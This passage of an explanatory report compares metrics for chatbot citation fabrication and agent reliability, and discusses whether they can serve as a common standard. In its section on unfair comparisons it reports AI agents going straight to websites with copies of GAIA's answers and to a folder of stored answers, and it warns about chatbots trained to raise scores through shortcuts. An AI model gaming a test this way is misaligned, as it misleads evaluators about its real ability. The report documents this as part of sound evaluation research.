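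One run per question can't show whether answers are stable. Estimating pass^k takes at least *k* runs of every question, and being confident that a chatbot answers a particular question reliably takes far more. A chatbot with only a 55% chance of answering a question correctly would still get it right five times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% on that question, with 95% confidence, would take 59 correct answers in a row.

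## Whether any metric can serve as a common standard

None of the metrics described so far can rank all chatbots fairly on its own. Researchers can calculate most of them for any chatbot, but the scores also depend on the questions, settings and checking procedure, which differ from study to study. Some could support fair comparisons if researchers agreed on those details.

### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

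In *Citation Drift*, Seetha Ram calls his framework standardized and model-agnostic. The second term can stand for three different claims:

- Computability: anyone can calculate the metric for any system from its outputs.
- Comparability: equal scores mean the same thing for different systems.
- Stable rankings: the systems stay in the same order if researchers change the topics, prompts or verifier.

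Seetha Ram argues only for computability, writing that the framework "can be applied to any LLM". This is useful because the formulas need no access to a model's internals, so outsiders can apply them to commercial chatbots. They could also run the same script on a chatbot every month to detect changes. But Seetha Ram tested only four Llama models and left GPT and Claude to future work, so the paper offers little evidence that scores are comparable or rankings are stable.

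| Metric | Computable for any system? | When equal scores mean the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | Yes, with a verifier | Same prompts and verifier, and similar numbers of citations |
| Turn stability | Yes | Same script, and similar shares of invented works among the repeats |
| Drift entropy | Not until someone lists the kinds of change | Not on its own, since zero can mean that every citation stayed or that every one disappeared |
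| Willingness to cite | Yes | Prompts that ask for citations in the same way |
| Jaccard similarity between runs | Yes | Lists of similar length, and the same rule for what counts as a match |
| Citation precision | Only if the judge can read the sources | Same judge and same rules for matching citations to claims |

Two lists of different lengths can never have a perfect Jaccard similarity. If a chatbot cites five works in one run and ten in the next, the similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if the second list includes all five. A chatbot whose lists vary in length can therefore score lower than one that always cites ten works.

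Model rankings can change with the verifier's cut-off. When Naser lowered it from 80 to 65, 10 of the 45 possible pairs of models changed order. Even models with very different scores could switch places. GPT-5-nano's fabrication rate was 22 percentage points lower than GPT-4o-mini's at a cut-off of 80 but about one point higher at 65.

Rankings changed less in *GhostCite* when the researchers turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning. Only 3 of 78 pairs of models changed order, although the search function may not have worked properly. Changing the topic had clearer effects. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated citations far less often than GPT-5 overall (21.8% against 50.9%) but slightly more often on the topic of digital libraries (97.2% against 93.0%).

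### The same models in different studies

Three of the studies tested some of the same models. The table shows their fabrication rates, with Naser's looser cut-off in a separate column.

| Model | Seetha Ram | Naser, cut-off 80 | Naser, cut-off 65 | *GhostCite* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | – | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.7% | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.6% | 49.4% | 18.0% | – |

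Headline rates differ widely between studies, but the models rank in the same order. Maverick does better than Scout in both studies that tested those two, and DeepSeek does better than Maverick in both studies that tested that pair. This is weak evidence of a stable ranking, because two studies that share only two models would agree on their order half the time by chance. The order of DeepSeek and Maverick also reverses at Naser's looser cut-off.

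DeepSeek leads Maverick by 4.6 points in Naser's study and by 31.6 in *GhostCite*. Web search doesn't explain the difference, because *GhostCite*'s gap was still 29.5 points with search and reasoning off. Unreadable answers don't explain it either, because both models kept to the required format about 97% of the time. The gap in *GhostCite* is also far too large to be due to chance.

The reading lists Naser supplied probably explain a small part of the difference. The citation counts suggest that each model copied 3,030 citations from those lists without error. If so, DeepSeek fabricated 45.0% of its remaining citations and Maverick 53.4%. The gap for citations from memory would then be 8.4 points, still far below 31.6 points.

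The remaining possible explanations are the topics, the prompts and the verifier. *GhostCite* covered only computer science, while three of Naser's four fields lie outside it, so DeepSeek may be especially good at computer science. *GhostCite* also required an exact number of references, while Naser set only a minimum and asked for papers the models were confident existed. Maverick may do worse when asked for an exact number.

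The verifiers could matter too, because *GhostCite*'s CiteVerifier ignores authors and year. A score of 65 to 79 on Naser's scale could mean a garbled title, which CiteVerifier would reject, or a correct title with other details wrong, which it would accept. If it accepted all of DeepSeek's citations in that range and none of Maverick's, the gap for citations from memory would be about 32 points, enough to explain the whole difference. That split is unlikely, because Naser found a similar mix of errors in most of the models.

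The published percentages can't separate these three explanations, because all three factors changed at once. But anyone could test the verifier's effect by running CiteVerifier, which is open source, on the citations Naser has published. If DeepSeek's lead stayed small, the verifier would not be the main cause.

Scout's results are even harder to reconcile. It trails Maverick by 47.9 points in *Citation Drift* but by 15.9 in Naser's study, or 6.2 at the looser cut-off. Both models had higher fabrication rates on Seetha Ram's task, although it should have been easier because it supplied paragraphs about famous papers. His verifier probably rejected some real papers, so the rates may reflect the checking more than the models.

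### One score or several

A single overall score, such as the Reference Hallucination Score, is convenient for someone choosing a chatbot. But whoever designs it has to decide how much each part counts, and that decision can determine which chatbot ranks first.

Suppose two chatbots get these results:

| | Citations that exist | Claims their sources support | Overlap between runs | Equal weights | Weights of 20%, 70% and 10% |
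|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 98% | 60% | 80% | 79.3 | 69.6 |
| Chatbot B | 90% | 80% | 40% | 70.0 | 78.0 |

A ranks higher with equal weights, but B ranks higher if support gets the most weight. Neither set of weights is wrong. A librarian who maintains a reading list might prefer A, and a doctor checking a treatment would probably prefer B.

Some combined scores avoid arbitrary weights by counting how many items pass every test. For example, the certified claim rate is the share of claims that have a genuine quotation that fully supports them. Its meaning is clear, but it doesn't show which test the other claims failed. It also can't include drift or run-to-run variation, because measuring those requires comparing pairs of answers.

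Pykälä and Kaski argue that no single number can describe how consistent a research agent is, because consistency depends on the system, the prompt, the subject and the kind of item counted. Their experiment supports only part of this claim, since it varied only the kind of item. But the reversal of Claude and GPT-5 in digital libraries suggests that they are right about subjects, at least for fabrication.

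Their argument doesn't rule out a standard test. If every system answers the same questions under the same conditions, the scores are comparable for those questions, but they don't show whether the ranking would hold for others.

### A profile of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose reporting a profile instead. They study agents that carry out tasks with tools, and their twelve metrics cover four areas:

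- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety combines how often it breaks rules with how serious the violations are.

A Princeton University team tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (a simulated airline help desk). Each model attempted every task five times. The table shows the consistency metrics, with results from the team's results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

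| Consistency metric | Calculation | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between the runs' sequences of actions, as a share of the longer sequence | 0.58–0.78 |
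| Resources | *e* to the power of −*v*, where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean | 0.68–0.81 |

The agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The benchmark also made a large difference to scores. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

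Outcome consistency falls sharply when an agent's results vary between runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, but four successes give only 0.36 and three give 0.04. Like agreement between runs, outcome consistency can be high for an agent that fails consistently. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency was 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. Another agent completed 50.3% but had the lowest score, 0.55.

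Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency partly depends on it. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², so an agent can earn a respectable score just by failing most of the time. The minimum is about 0.44 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy and almost zero for the one with 50.3%.

The score also depends on the number of runs. With *K* independent runs of a task, its expected value is

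(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *K*

where *p* is now the agent's true chance of success. If that chance is 50%, the score should be zero, but five runs give 0.2 on average and two runs give 0.5. This doesn't affect comparisons among the 15 agents, which all had five runs, but it would affect comparisons with a study that used a different number.

Even the formula for outcome consistency changed during 2026. *New Paper*, a summary of the February version, reported scores of 30% to 75%. Four readers then noticed that the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five scored the same as one with three. The team corrected the formula for the final version. This explains part of the rise to 55% to 87%, although the team also added newer models and repaired the test software.

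Rabanser and colleagues do publish a single score too, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because averaging could hide rare but catastrophic failures. The agents in fifth and sixth place both score 0.84:

| Place | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Half the weight on consistency | No weight on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
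| Fifth | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Sixth | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

In the last two columns, the other two areas share the remaining weight equally. The fifth-placed agent outscores the sixth-placed one if consistency counts for more than about 29% of the total, and falls behind it if consistency counts for less. Rabanser and colleagues encourage users to choose their own weights and leave out areas that don't matter to them. Someone brainstorming, for example, may prefer an agent that gives different ideas each time.

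A profile suits citations better than a single score because it shows each kind of failure separately. But not all twelve metrics would be easy to apply to citations. Comparing the order of actions, for example, requires a log of each step, which a commercial chatbot may not show. Rabanser and colleagues didn't measure citations, so their results don't show which chatbots cite reliably.

### What makes comparisons unfair

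Turning on web search can change which model ranks higher. In the *HALLUHARD* tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated less than Claude Opus 4.5 when neither used search, but more when both did. In *GhostCite*, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Llama 4 Maverick with search and reasoning both off, but 11.5 points behind with both on. A table that mixes systems with and without search may therefore reflect differences in settings more than differences between models. A fair test could compare models by giving them all the same search tool, or compare products by leaving each company's own search on.

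Gaps in databases can make chatbots look less reliable in some subjects and languages. Suppose a verifier finds 98% of real works in English but only 80% of those in another language. A chatbot that fabricates 10% of its citations would then appear to fabricate 11.8% in English and 28% in the other language. Citing more local research would therefore make a chatbot look worse.

Naser describes an experiment in which Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 citations from four models against CrossRef and found hallucination rates above 80% for prompts that mentioned lower-income countries. The models may well know less about research on those countries, but real papers could also have gone unmatched because some local journals don't register DOIs.

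Commercial systems can change without users noticing. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, note that chat services routinely switch models mid-conversation because of upgrades, routing decisions or fallbacks. The new model must then continue from text that another model wrote. They test the effect by having one model write the early turns and another the last, then comparing the result with a conversation that used one model throughout. If a service switches models between turns 2 and 3, a drop in turn stability might reflect the switch rather than either model's tendency to change its citations.

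Published test questions are another problem, because a system can learn or look up the answers. The Princeton team found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website with a copy of GAIA's answers. The test software had also stored the correct answers in a folder the agent could open. The team removed the answers and blocked the known copies, but blocking websites doesn't help if the questions were in a model's training data. A citation test built on a fixed, public list of papers would have the same weakness.

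Developers may also train chatbots to raise the score itself. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security if the underlying failures remain. A chatbot could score well on several citation metrics through easy shortcuts, such as citing only a few famous papers, never changing a reference or copying sentences from the sources. Reporting other metrics alongside these would expose most of the shortcuts. For instance, the number of real works cited would show whether a chatbot cites too few, and the share of invented works repeated would show whether it keeps references even when they are false.

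### What a shared protocol would have to fix

A shared protocol would need to specify at least the following:

- The prompts, including how many citations they request, whether they supply any papers, and whether the chatbot may answer that it knows of none.
- The topics, languages and publication dates. Some questions should stay secret, with new ones added regularly.
- The system, including the model version, the date, the search and reasoning settings, and whether researchers used the public app or a programming interface.
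- The verifier, including its databases and cut-off. Researchers should check a sample of its verdicts by hand for each chatbot and each language.
- The judge, including which model it is and whether several sources may support a claim together.
- The rule for treating two citations as the same work.
- The treatment of missing citations, refusals and unreadable answers, which researchers should count and report instead of dropping.
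- The number of questions and runs, with margins of error that allow for several citations coming from one answer.

A protocol also needs a way to compare results over time, because new questions may be harder than old ones. One solution is to keep an open model unchanged and test it alongside every new system. If its fabrication rate rises from 20% to 25% on a new set of questions, the new questions are probably harder, or the verifier has become stricter. This wouldn't work if the old model's training data had covered the earlier questions but not the new ones.

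Such a protocol would make scores comparable but wouldn't guarantee stable rankings. To test stability, researchers could repeat part of the study with a second set of prompts and a second verifier, then report how many pairs of systems changed order, which would be more informative about the ranking than more precise scores.

### Work on official standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published general guidance that could support such a protocol. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe two of its documents in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) organizes an institution's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. TEVV-Athlon, an initial public draft in 2026, divides an evaluation into four stages: stating its objectives, designing tests for the context, applying the measurements and questioning the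 resulting evidence.

According to Pan and colleagues, both documents give guidance on running an evaluation but don't prescribe a particular score. An organization could follow either one and still choose its own definition of a fabricated citation. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main challenges for AI reliability in general.

They propose that any claim of reliability should state what counts as a failure, the conditions under which the system operates, and the evidence. If the model, prompt or tools change, the organization should retest whatever the change affects. They would also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains.

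NIST has also drafted guidance on benchmark evaluations. In its comments on the draft, Princeton University argues that current benchmarks measure almost only accuracy, and offers the framework by Rabanser and colleagues for measuring reliability. Rabanser and colleagues treat standardization as unfinished, and ask which formulas the field should adopt and what reference software and shared test data it would need.
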